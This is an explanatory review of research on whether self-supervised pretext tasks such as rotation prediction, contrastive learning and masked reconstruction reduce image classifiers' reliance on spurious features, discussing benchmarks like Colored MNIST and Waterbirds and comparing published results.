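# Do self-supervised pretext tasks reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious features?

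## Biased training data and self-supervised pretext tasks

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training does not separate the properties that determine a label from those that merely accompany it. When an irrelevant property accompanies a label in nearly every training image, a network can score well by detecting that property alone, but it then fails on images where the property and the label do not occur together. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. The problem is also called shortcut learning, dataset bias or simplicity bias. It affects larger models too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about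 pictures, on 124 misleading patterns of this kind, and even the best models frequently relied on them.

Self-supervised learning trains a network without human labels by using a pretext task, whose targets a program computes from the input itself. For example, the program might rotate a photograph and train the network to predict the rotation. Researchers developed such tasks mainly to avoid the cost of labelling. They also use these tasks against bias, in the hope that a network that must also solve another problem about an image will encode more of the image than the one property that is enough to predict the label.

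### Digits coloured by class

The standard toy example uses MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Researchers colour the digits so that most zeros are red, most ones are yellow, and so on through ten colours, and then train a network to name the digit. Shape is the core feature because it determines the label and still predicts it when circumstances change. Colour is the spurious feature, which accompanies the label in the training data but does not determine it. A red zero is a bias-aligned example because its colour is the usual one for its label, and a green zero is a bias-conflicting example.

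The bias ratio, ρ, is the share of training examples that are bias-aligned. Its value when colour and label are not associated depends on the number of colours. It is 10% with ten equally common colours and 50% with two. The bias ratio also differs from the correlation coefficient, r. For two equally common labels and two equally common colours, r = 2ρ − 1, so a bias ratio of 95% corresponds to a correlation of 0.90.

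In a training set of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, with ρ = 99.5%, 49,750 images are bias-aligned and 250 are bias-conflicting, about 25 for each digit. A model that classifies by colour alone gets 99.5% accuracy on the training set, but only 10%, or chance level, on test images whose colour is independent of the digit. The 250 bias-conflicting images are the only evidence in the training set that shape, not colour, determines the label.

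### Four test sets and two measures

Most of the experiments on this question use a few datasets. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) describe a widely used version of Colored MNIST, with 60,000 training images and some random variation around each of the ten colours. They also built Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its spurious feature is the way each image has been altered. For example, one class mostly appears with simulated snow, another with fog, and another with changed contrast. A second version uses different corruptions, mainly types of noise and blur.

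Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. The training set is small, with 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. They also turned CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, into a test of whether a network can tell blond hair from dark without using gender. Its training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men. A single bias ratio describes CelebA badly, because its blond people are mostly women but its dark-haired people are about half women and half men. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, therefore use their own versions of both datasets, with equal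 numbers of images per label and a bias ratio of 95% for Waterbirds and 99% for CelebA. Scores on these versions can't be compared directly with scores on the originals.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature when the test set has the same bias as the training set, because predictions based on that feature are still mostly correct. Unbiased accuracy and worst-group accuracy avoid this problem. Unbiased accuracy is either measured on test data where the spurious feature is independent of the label or averaged equally over all groups, where a group is one combination of label and spurious feature value. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A model that uses only the spurious feature has a worst-group accuracy of 0% on all of these datasets. Its unbiased accuracy is 10% on the ten-class datasets but 50% on Waterbirds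 and CelebA, so an unbiased accuracy of 50% can mean total failure on Waterbirds or CelebA but partial success on a ten-class dataset.

The two measures matter because the usual average can be high even when a network does poorly on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with plain training, which minimises the average classification error on the training set without correcting for bias (also called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). The network's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. That average weights each group by its share of the biased training set, so it is not an unbiased accuracy, although readers sometimes mistake it for one.

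Nam and colleagues measured how much worse plain training performs as the bias ratio rises. The counts below are calculated from the training set sizes, and the CIFAR figures are for the version with snow and fog.

| Bias ratio | Colored MNIST: bias-conflicting images | Colored MNIST: unbiased accuracy | Corrupted CIFAR-10: bias-conflicting images | Corrupted CIFAR-10: unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
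| 95% | 3,000 | 77.6% | 2,500 | 45.2% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 62.3% | 1,000 | 30.2% |
| 99% | 600 | 50.3% | 500 | 22.7% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 35.3% | 250 | 17.9% |

Networks trained on unbiased versions of the same data scored 96.4% and 80.0%. When Zhao and colleagues left only 30 bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST, plain training fell to 14.1%, close to chance. At the ratios in the table, their plain-training scores on Colored MNIST (45.4% at a ratio of 99.5%) are higher than Nam and colleagues', perhaps partly because they trained for twice as long, so comparisons are safest within one paper. Scores also depend on when in training they are measured. Many papers report the best score that a network reached at any point, and picking that point takes unbiased data that a practitioner would not have. On Zhao and colleagues' version of CelebA, plain training scores 77.4% at its best point and 71.0%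 at its end.

### Why networks take the easier feature

Part of the explanation is that bias-conflicting images are rare. Plain training adjusts the network to lower its average loss, and at ρ = 99.5% only one in 200 of the images in that average is bias-conflicting. Zhao and colleagues measure an image's influence on the network as 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the network currently assigns to the correct label. At the start of training on a ten-class problem, p is about 0.1 for every image, so all images have about the same influence, and the 49,750 bias-aligned images together have about 199 times the influence of the 250 bias-conflicting ones.

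The predominance of bias-aligned images doesn't fully explain why the network relies on colour, because shape labels those images equally well. Nam and colleagues investigated by swapping the roles of the two features. With a bias ratio of 99%, they trained one network to name the digit, with colour as the spurious feature, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature. The first reached 50.3% unbiased accuracy, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. The second reached 99.97%, against 100%, so an equally strong bias did almost no harm. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the bias likewise severely impaired object recognition but hardly affected the recognition of corruptions. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does damage only when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

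They also followed the loss through training. When the spurious feature is the easier one, the loss on bias-aligned images drops quickly towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images at first rises because the network is learning a rule that is wrong for them. The loss on bias-conflicting images starts to fall only once the network has almost nothing left to learn from the bias-aligned ones. By then a large network can memorise the exceptions, and the Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it does. Their plainly trained network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still got 40% of the worst group wrong at test time.

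One weakness of this account is that it has no independent definition of "easier"; Nam and colleagues infer which feature is easier from which one the network learns. They did vary the difficulty directly, with mixed results. Harsher corruption lowered unbiased accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 35.4% to 22.7%, as the account predicts, but it also makes the objects harder to see. On Colored MNIST, changing the amount of random variation in the colours made almost no difference. The early timing is better supported, and it is the part of the claim that matters for pretext tasks. They would have to teach the network the core feature before, or while, it comes to rely on the easy one.

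### The main pretext tasks

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) train a network to predict whether each image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They argue that to do this well, the network has to locate the main object and recognise its type and usual orientation. The task does not work for round objects. It is attractive for coloured digits because a uniform colour looks the same at every angle, so the network can only use the digit's shape to predict the rotation.

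Contrastive learning brings two altered views of one image together in feature space and pushes other images away. In SimCLR, the version of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a program takes a batch of N images and makes two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. An encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into features, processes all 2N views, and a small extra network maps the features to the vectors that the loss compares. For each view, the loss is

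−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the view and its partner, the sum runs over all the other 2N − 1 views including the partner, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is small when a view resembles its partner much more than it resembles anything else. After training, the small extra network goes in the bin and the encoder stays. The choice of alterations decides what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so that a histogram of pixel values is enough to match them, and they added colour distortion to block that route. A pretext task, in other words, can have a shortcut of its own.

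The third kind is masked reconstruction. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, divide an image into patches, remove a random 75% of them, and pass only the rest to the encoder. A second, smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the missing pixels. Language models such as BERT learn in a similar way, by filling in missing words, but BERT typically hides only 15% of its input. Images need a higher share hidden because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network can fill a small gap by continuing the surrounding texture.

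According to *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), the dominant approach is now self-distillation. Like contrastive learning, it trains for agreement between views, but one version of the network supplies the targets for another. *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer* (2026) notes that DINOv2 and DINOv3, two prominent encoders of this type, add a masked-prediction task.

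### Three ways to use a pretext task

An auxiliary pretext task runs alongside classification. The network has one encoder and two outputs, and training minimises the classification loss plus the pretext loss multiplied by a weight λ. Zhao and colleagues added rotation prediction on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and a form of contrastive learning on Waterbirds, which raised unbiased accuracy by between 5 and 11 percentage points over plain training.

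The pretext task can also come first, with the classifier trained afterwards. In self-supervised pretraining on the same biased data, the encoder trains on the coloured digits without seeing a label. It therefore cannot learn the association between colour and label from its training targets, but the association remains in the images, since nearly every zero is still red. Researchers then either freeze the encoder and fit a linear head, a final linear layer that turns features into a label, or fine-tune the whole network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the encoder from He et al. scored 73.5% with a linear head and 84.9% after fine-tuning, so a poor score from a linear head does not prove that the information is missing from the network.

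Pretraining on a large outside dataset differs from pretraining on the biased training set because the outside data may include many waterbirds on land and many blond men. If the resulting classifier does better, the improvement may come from the extra images and not from the pretext task. The usual baselines make the comparison even harder, because "plain training" on Waterbirds and CelebA normally starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

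### Having a feature and using it

A linear head may ignore a core feature that the encoder has captured. Suppose an encoder reduces each image in a two-class problem to two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, each either +1 or −1. Shape is hard to read, so its number matches the label in only 90% of images, while the colour number matches it in 99.5%. If their errors are independent and the classes are equally common, the head with the lowest average loss gives shape a weight of ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.2, and colour a weight of ln(0.995/0.005), about 5.3. Because the colour weight is larger, the prediction follows colour whenever the two disagree, so unbiased accuracy is 50% and worst-group accuracy is zero. If the head is refitted on data where colour is independent of the label, the weight on colour goes to zero and accuracy becomes 90% in every group, without any change to the encoder.

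Real networks can come close to this picture. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%.

The claim that a pretext task "reduces reliance on spurious features" can mean that the encoder retains more of the core feature or that the finished classifier uses it. Fitting the head to balanced labels tests only the first, because colour then no longer helps the head predict the label. Testing the second requires training the head on the same biased labels that caused the reliance on colour.

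## Experiments that add a pretext task during classifier training

Experiments that add a pretext task during training test what the finished classifier uses, because its linear head learns from the biased labels throughout. Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind, adding pretext tasks at four bias ratios, both to plain training and to training that already corrects for bias. Researchers had first tried the technique earlier, on other problems.

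### Jigsaw puzzles and rotation in 2019

In *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues (2019) tried to train networks to recognise objects in a visual style absent from the training data. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles into one of 30 fixed arrangements. The network had to identify the arrangement and also name the object in unshuffled images. They used a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three of the styles and testing on the fourth. Averaged over the four test styles, the puzzles raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, from 71.5% to 73.4%. Using rotation prediction instead of the puzzles gave 72.1%. With the puzzles, accuracy rose most on sketches, from 60.0% to 65.2%, and fell by a point on photographs.

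Carlucci and colleagues also tried the puzzle loss with unshuffled images only, so that every puzzle had the same answer, and the advantage disappeared. The extra output and loss term therefore don't produce the advantage by themselves, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network benefits from solving the puzzles or just from processing shuffled images.

A few months later Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added rotation prediction with a weight λ of 0.5 to a classifier for CIFAR-10, the photographs from which Corrupted CIFAR-10 is made. They trained on clean images only. Average accuracy on images with fog, blur, noise and other corruptions rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, while accuracy on clean images changed little, from 94.7% to 95.5%. Rotation prediction also helped against randomly wrong training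 labels and, in combination with a standard defence, against tiny changes to an image that an attacker chooses to fool the network. Their reasoning is close to the argument about coloured digits. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they don't reveal whether the zebra is upside down. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) uses rotation prediction because it needs only one extra layer and should not lower classification accuracy.

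Neither 2019 study tested a spurious correlation. Carlucci and colleagues tested on an unfamiliar style, but the styles in their training data were not shortcuts to particular classes. Hendrycks and colleagues had no corruption in their training images. A network can improve on both tests by classifying unfamiliar-looking images more accurately, even if it never relied on a shortcut.

### Finding the bias-conflicting images and reweighting them

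Zhao and colleagues added the pretext task to a two-stage method for unlabelled biases. The first stage estimates which training images are bias-conflicting, and the second trains the classifier and gives those images more influence. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, had already presented both stages without a pretext task.

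The estimate comes from networks that are biased on purpose. If a network has learned only colour, it assigns a high probability p to the correct label of a red zero and a low one to that of a green zero, so 1 − p can serve as a score for how likely an image is to be bias-conflicting. The difficulty is that an ordinary network eventually memorises the green zeros as well, and their scores drop. Zhao and colleagues therefore train two biased networks with different starting weights and compare p with a threshold for each image:

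- If both networks are above the threshold, both learn from the image as usual.
- If both are below it, neither learns from the image.
- If only one is above it, that network has probably memorised an exception, and training pushes its loss on the image up, to make it forget.

The final score is an average over both networks and many points in training. Images that score at least 0.8 go into the bias-conflicting group. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, these scores reach an average precision of 98.8%, compared with 27.0% for scores from a plainly trained network. Average precision measures how reliably the bias-conflicting images rank at the top. On Waterbirds, which is harder, 78% of the images in the estimated group are bias-conflicting, and the group contains 65% of all bias-conflicting images.

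An obvious way to use the groups is to weight images by group size, so that at ρ = 99.5% each bias-conflicting image counts 199 times as much as a bias-aligned one. Zhao and colleagues found that this works at first and then wears off. The network memorises the few heavily weighted images, after which they hardly affect it, and the bias-aligned images take over again. Their alternative, gradient alignment, recalculates the weight at every training step t:

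rᵗ = Σ_conflicting (1 − p) / [ γ · Σ_aligned (1 − p) ].

Both sums run over the current batch, and p is now the probability that the classifier itself assigns to the correct label. The classification loss is rᵗ times the summed loss on the bias-aligned images, plus the summed loss on the bias-conflicting ones. Since an image's influence is 2 − 2p, rᵗ keeps the combined influence of the bias-aligned images at 1/γ times that of the bias-conflicting images, however many of each the batch contains. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1.6 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and to 1 on Waterbirds.

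Suppose a batch on Corrupted CIFAR-10 has 255 bias-aligned images and one bias-conflicting image. At the start, p is about 0.1 for all of them, and the weight rᵗ is 1/(1.6 × 255), or about 1/400. Later, when p has reached 0.99 on the bias-aligned images but only 0.2 on the bias-conflicting image, rᵗ is about 1/5. It has grown because the classifier has less left to learn from the bias-aligned images. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, with the true groups, gradient alignment has an unbiased accuracy of 77.7% at the end of training, compared with 51.8% for fixed weights.

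### The two added losses

On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the pretext task is rotation prediction. For an image x, the loss is

L_rot = ¼ Σ ℓ(f_rot(xₐ), a),

where a runs over 0, 1, 2 and 3, xₐ is the image turned by a × 90 degrees, f_rot is the network with its rotation output, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct rotation. A network that guesses has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. No class label enters the formula, and neither does the group an image belongs to.

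Zhao and colleagues considered the Waterbirds photographs large enough for a different task, dense contrastive learning. Ordinary contrastive learning compares whole images. The dense version divides each of the two views into a Z × Z grid and compares the features of single cells:

L_dense = (1/Z²) Σ_z −log [ exp(q_z·k_z⁺) / ( exp(q_z·k_z⁺) + Σᵢ exp(q_z·kᵢ⁻) ) ].

Here q_z is the feature vector of cell z in the first view, k_z⁺ is the vector of its partner in the second view, and the kᵢ⁻ are vectors of cells from other images, stored in a queue. The formula omits the constant τ. The partner is the cell in the second view whose features are most similar to those of cell z, compared before the last small network processes them.

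The dense loss makes the encoder represent every part of the picture, so encoding only the single cue that separates the classes is no longer enough. On Waterbirds this both helps and hurts, because many of the cells show water or forest, and the loss rewards representing those as much as the bird. The two views differ only by random cropping and mirroring. Without the colour distortion that Chen and colleagues added to SimCLR, the encoder can still match cells by colour.

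Zhao and colleagues report no results with a pretext task on Colored MNIST or CelebA. The lack of Colored MNIST results is unfortunate because the argument for rotation prediction is simplest on that dataset.

### How the gain changes with the bias ratio

The table gives unbiased accuracy without and with rotation prediction, with the gain in percentage points in brackets. "Estimated groups" and "true groups" both refer to gradient alignment, the first using the groups from the scoring stage and the second using the real ones. All scores are averages of three runs, measured at the end of training.

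| Training | ρ = 95% | ρ = 98% | ρ = 99% | ρ = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First set (snow, fog, contrast and others)** | | | | |
| Plain | 42.6 → 51.8 (9.2) | 27.7 → 38.5 (10.8) | 19.8 → 29.8 (10.0) | 15.6 → 23.7 (8.1) |
| Estimated groups | 59.6 → 63.5 (3.9) | 50.8 → 55.7 (4.9) | 40.9 → 50.1 (9.2) | 34.3 → 44.5 (10.2) |
| True groups | 59.1 → 63.6 (4.5) | 49.9 → 57.0 (7.1) | 41.8 → 52.2 (10.4) | 32.8 → 45.6 (12.8) |
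| **Second set (mainly noise and blur)** | | | | |
| Plain | 39.3 → 47.9 (8.6) | 25.3 → 34.5 (9.2) | 18.5 → 26.4 (7.9) | 14.2 → 20.2 (6.0) |
| Estimated groups | 62.2 → 65.1 (2.9) | 55.4 → 59.0 (3.6) | 49.3 → 55.0 (5.7) | 40.5 → 48.6 (8.1) |
| True groups | 62.8 → 64.7 (1.9) | 55.8 → 59.9 (4.1) | 50.1 → 56.5 (6.4) | 42.6 → 50.6 (8.0) |

On Waterbirds, which was tested only at a ratio of 95%, adding dense contrastive learning raised the score from 75.7% to 80.8% for plain training, from 85.5% to 86.9% for gradient alignment with estimated groups, and from 87.7% to 89.5% for gradient alignment with true groups.

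The classifier does better with the pretext task in every comparison. Some margins are small for three runs, such as the 1.9 points on the second set, where both standard deviations are about one point. The differences between neighbouring columns are often too small to rely on, but the trend from 95% to 99.5% is clear. With rebalanced training, the gain rises with the bias at every step on both sets, whereas with plain training it peaks at 98% and then falls.

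The importance of the fall depends on how the gain is measured. On the first set, the gain under plain training is 22% of the baseline score at ρ = 95%, 39% at 98%, 51% at 99% and 52% at 99.5%. Distance from chance is more informative, since guessing scores 10%. At ρ = 99.5%, rotation prediction raises that distance from 5.6 points to 13.7, so it still helps when the bias is severe, although the classifier remains poor at 23.7% accuracy. Nam and colleagues' network reached 80.0% on unbiased data. If that is roughly the ceiling, rotation prediction closes 25% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling at ρ = 95%, but only 13% at ρ = 99.5%.

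The rise under rebalanced training is also less dramatic by the same calculation. With true groups on the first set, rotation prediction closes 22%, 24%, 27% and 27% of the shortfall at the four ratios. The gain in points nearly triples from the first ratio to the last, mostly because the shortfall grows.

### Do the gains come from the bias-aligned images?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gains at high ratios to the lack of variety among the bias-conflicting images. They argue that rebalancing gains little from so few images, whereas self-supervision helps the network find "more general characteristics" in the plentiful bias-aligned ones.

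The mechanism is plausible. At ρ = 99.5% there are about 25 bias-conflicting trucks and 4,975 bias-aligned ones. Gradient alignment gives the 25 more combined influence than the 4,975, which removes the incentive to classify by corruption but also discards most of what the classifier could learn about trucks from the larger group. A random batch of 256 images has a 28% chance of containing no bias-conflicting images, in which case rᵗ is zero and, by the formula, the classifier learns nothing from the batch. Rotation prediction can use all those images at full weight because it doesn't need their labels.

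The pretext task does more than make up for errors in the estimated groups, and it probably doesn't do that at all. On the first set at ρ = 99.5%, the scoring stage finds about 237 of the 250 bias-conflicting images but wrongly includes about 75 bias-aligned images. True groups have no such errors, yet the gain from the pretext task is larger with them (12.8 points) than with estimated groups (10.2 points). The scoring also takes place before the pretext task is added to training, so the task can't have improved it.

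Under plain training, the bias-aligned images have their full influence from the start, yet the pretext task still adds 8 to 11 points on the first set. One possible explanation is that rotation prediction improves what the encoder captures about shape, but the head leaves much of this information unused because it still learns from labels that the corruption predicts 99.5% of the time. Rebalancing would then let the head use this information. This explanation fits the way the two remedies combine. On the first set at ρ = 95%, rotation prediction adds less to gradient alignment with true groups than to plain training (4.5 points against 9.2), perhaps because both remedies correct the same problem. At ρ = 99.5%, it adds more (12.8 against 8.1).

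However, that reading goes beyond what Zhao and colleagues measured. They did not fit a balanced head to the encoders, which would have shown what each one retained. They also did not test their explanation directly by applying the rotation loss to the bias-aligned images alone and then to the bias-conflicting ones alone. Their maps of the image regions that drive each prediction on Waterbirds mostly highlight the bird under gradient alignment, both with and without the pretext task, so they provide little evidence of what the task adds.

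A training set containing only bias-aligned images (ρ = 100%) would be another good test, since the network would have to learn everything about shape from those images. Zhao and colleagues note that gradient alignment does not apply there, because there are no bias-conflicting images to balance against. Rotation prediction could still be added to plain training, but they give no result for this setting. Their most extreme experiment used Colored MNIST with 30 bias-conflicting images and no pretext task. Gradient alignment reached 53.9% accuracy, while plain training stayed close to chance.

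### Computation, rotated inputs and general robustness

A pretext task gives the network more images per step, new image angles, and an additional training objective. Any of these could raise accuracy without the network learning anything special about shape. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation during training but ran no control for it.

Their other results make extra computation an unlikely explanation. On the first set, plain training peaked at 44.9% at ρ = 95% and 17.9% at ρ = 99.5%, while networks with rotation prediction finished training at 51.8% and 23.7%. Plain training gets worse towards its end, so more of it would hardly help. At ρ = 99.5%, gradient alignment with estimated groups peaked at 35.0% without the pretext task and finished at 44.5% with it. On Waterbirds, the gap in the same comparison is only 0.8 points (86.1% against 86.9%).

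The lack of a control for the rotated inputs is a more serious gap. The encoder processes every image at four angles, which is a form of data augmentation, and the images otherwise undergo only random cropping and mirroring. A control would train the classifier on the rotated images with their ordinary class labels, without training it to predict the angle. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from predicting the rotation.

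Part of the gain in Zhao and colleagues' experiments may come from general robustness to corruption. The network may recognise a truck in fog more easily, whether or not it has stopped treating fog as a sign of some other class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that rotation prediction improved accuracy on corrupted images by 4.6 points in a network with no shortcut to unlearn, and their corruptions largely overlap with those in Corrupted CIFAR-10. There is some evidence that general robustness doesn't explain the whole gain. Hendrycks and colleagues found a much larger improvement for Gaussian noise (11.6 points) than for frost (4.2), so general robustness should help more on the second set, which includes noise and blur, but the gains under plain training are slightly larger on the first. This evidence is weak because the networks and training schedules differ. A rotation experiment on an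 unbiased version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 would be more informative, since any improvement there could not come from reduced reliance on the corruption.

Not every form of regularisation works. Zhao and colleagues also tested a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which others had proposed for this problem. On the first set, it ended at 40.5% at ρ = 95% and 14.9% at ρ = 99.5%, both slightly below plain training.

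Zhao and colleagues started the Waterbirds networks from ImageNet weights, so the encoder could already represent birds and backgrounds before training on biased labels. The 5.1-point gain under plain training might mean that dense contrastive learning helped the network learn new features of birds, or that it kept the network from losing features it already had. They used rotation only on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and dense contrastive learning only on Waterbirds, so the smaller gains on Waterbirds could be due to the task, the data or the starting weights. They also don't give the weight λ of the pretext loss, so it is unclear how sensitive the gains are to it.

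### Masked reconstruction on Waterbirds

No published study seems to have replicated the Corrupted CIFAR-10 results. The closest independent test, by Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, is less encouraging. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on the original Waterbirds data and had it reconstruct masked parts of the same images as an auxiliary task. They also tried penalizing the size of the features that the network passes to its two outputs, which limits how much information the features can carry. They chose the model without using group labels and averaged the scores over five runs.

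| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 80.1% |
| Plain + masked reconstruction | 80.1% |
| Plain + feature penalty | 82.0% |
| Plain + both | 83.3% |

The pretext task alone added nothing. Combining it with the penalty gained 3.2 points, but the standard deviations were 3.4 to 5.4 points, so even that gain is uncertain. The pattern was the same when Kulkarni and colleagues used group labels on held-out data to choose the model: 85.4% for plain training, 85.3% with the pretext task, 86.4% with the penalty and 87.5% with both.

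Kulkarni and colleagues had arrived at the penalty through a toy problem. Each example consists of two numbers, one core and one spurious, and the spurious number matches the label in 900 of 1,000 training examples. The auxiliary task is to recover both numbers from noisy copies. When the size of the shared layer's weights was tightly limited, the auxiliary task raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 94.0%. When the limit was loose, the task lowered worst-group accuracy from 48.3% to zero. A network with spare capacity can encode both features, so it can reconstruct both numbers and still classify by the spurious one. The improvement under the tight limit also depends on how they built the data, because the core feature varies more than the spurious one and so matters more for reconstruction.

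Kulkarni and colleagues got a different result with text. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments, where mentions of a group such as Muslims or women can act as the spurious feature. On a small version of the dataset, adding masked-word prediction raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3% without the penalty, but only to 53.7% with it. The standard deviations were four to seven points, so both the improvement and the effect of the penalty could be noise.

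Pretraining was essential. From random starting weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 4.5% with plain training and 1.7% with the pretext task and penalty. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too small for a network to learn to reconstruct images well, and that a pretext task the network can't solve doesn't usefully constrain its features. Rotation prediction may have helped on Corrupted CIFAR-10 because that dataset has ten times as many images and the task has only four possible answers.

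The study differs from Zhao and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment in its pretext task, network, dataset version and accuracy measure, so it doesn't contradict their 5.1-point gain. But it shows that adding a pretext task to a pretrained network doesn't always improve accuracy on the worst group.

### Pretext tasks in vision-language models

*V-GIFT* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. Many of the training questions for these models can be answered from the wording alone, so a model can learn to neglect the image. The paper turns rotation prediction and two other pretext tasks into questions with text answers, such as what angle an image has been rotated by. The wording of these questions doesn't reveal the answer. The paper adds them to the training data in amounts equal to 3% to 10% of the original set.

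The mixture improved several models' results on tests of visual perception. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, the researchers compared runs with equal numbers of training steps. The gains remained, so extra computation does not explain them. Mixing the questions into the main training also helped more than using them in a separate stage before or after it.

*V-GIFT* attributes the problem to how these models use visual features. It cites evidence that their image encoders already capture the relevant details but that the language model downstream fails to use them. If that is right, a pretext task can change how a model uses its features even when the features were already adequate. However, the paper's tests cover skills such as counting and judging positions, and the shortcut it addresses is ignoring the whole image. A model that has learned to make more use of an image could still rely on the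 water behind a bird to identify its species.

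## Experiments that test what pretrained features retain

Researchers can test what an encoder has learned, separately from what a classifier uses, by freezing the encoder and fitting a new linear head to unbiased data. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) used this method in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* to compare encoders trained with and without labels on the same biased images. Under an extreme bias, the self-supervised encoders retained much more of the core feature than the supervised one. But when the heads, like the encoders, were trained on the biased data, the classifiers were equally poor.

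### Two heads on one encoder

Shi and colleagues trained encoders in three ways, using only biased data. The supervised encoder learned to classify images using the biased labels. The self-supervised encoders used SimCLR or one of two related methods, SimSiam and BYOL, which train an encoder to represent two views of an image similarly without pushing the representations of different images apart. The autoencoders learned to compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. Shi and colleagues then froze each encoder and fitted two linear heads to it, a biased head trained on the biased data and an unbiased head trained on labelled images without the spurious correlation.

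This gives three accuracies for each encoder:

- I is the accuracy of the biased head on biased test data.
- B is the accuracy of the biased head on unbiased test data.
- U is the accuracy of the unbiased head on unbiased test data.

Linear head bias is b = U − B, and shift sensitivity is s = I − U. Adding them gives

I − B = b + s.

The left side is the accuracy that an ordinary classifier loses when the spurious correlation disappears. Linear head bias is the part of this lost accuracy that a new head can recover without changing the encoder, and shift sensitivity is the rest. U measures whether the features retain the core feature, and B measures whether a classifier trained on biased labels uses it. Shi and colleagues recommend U as the standard measure, and they base their claims about robustness mostly on U and s.

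### Synthetic images with a perfect correlation

Each image in their first dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the biased data, a 0 always appears with an automobile and a 1 with a plane, so r = 1 and there are no bias-conflicting images. The digit is the spurious feature and the vehicle is the core feature. The unbiased data pair digits and vehicles at random. The second dataset, CdSprites, contains simple drawings of ovals, hearts and squares. Shape is the core feature, and at r = 1 each shape has its own colour.

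The table gives accuracy on the core feature, averaged over the methods of each type and over five runs. The last column is U − b.

| Encoder | U (unbiased head) | b | s | B (biased head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST-CIFAR, vehicle (chance 50%)** | | | | |
| Self-supervised | 86.1% | 34.8 | 13.7 | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder | 79.9% | 29.3 | 20.0 | 50.6% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 0.8 | 47.6 | 50.7% |
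| **CdSprites, shape (chance 33.3%)** | | | | |
| Self-supervised | 82.7% | 49.3 | 17.3 | 33.4% |
| Autoencoder | 52.5% | 19.1 | 47.5 | 33.4% |
| Supervised | 44.0% | 10.7 | 56.0 | 33.3% |

With an unbiased head, the self-supervised encoders score about 35 points higher than the supervised one on MNIST-CIFAR and 39 points higher on CdSprites. With a biased head, every classifier scores at about chance, regardless of how its encoder was trained.

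The total loss of accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR is also almost the same, at 48.5 points for the self-supervised encoders and 48.4 for the supervised one, but the sources of the loss differ. The supervised encoder retains hardly any information about the vehicle that a new head could use, so nearly all of its loss is shift sensitivity. The self-supervised encoders retain that information, but the biased head barely uses it, so most of their loss is linear head bias. Features can therefore improve a great deal while the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature stays the same.

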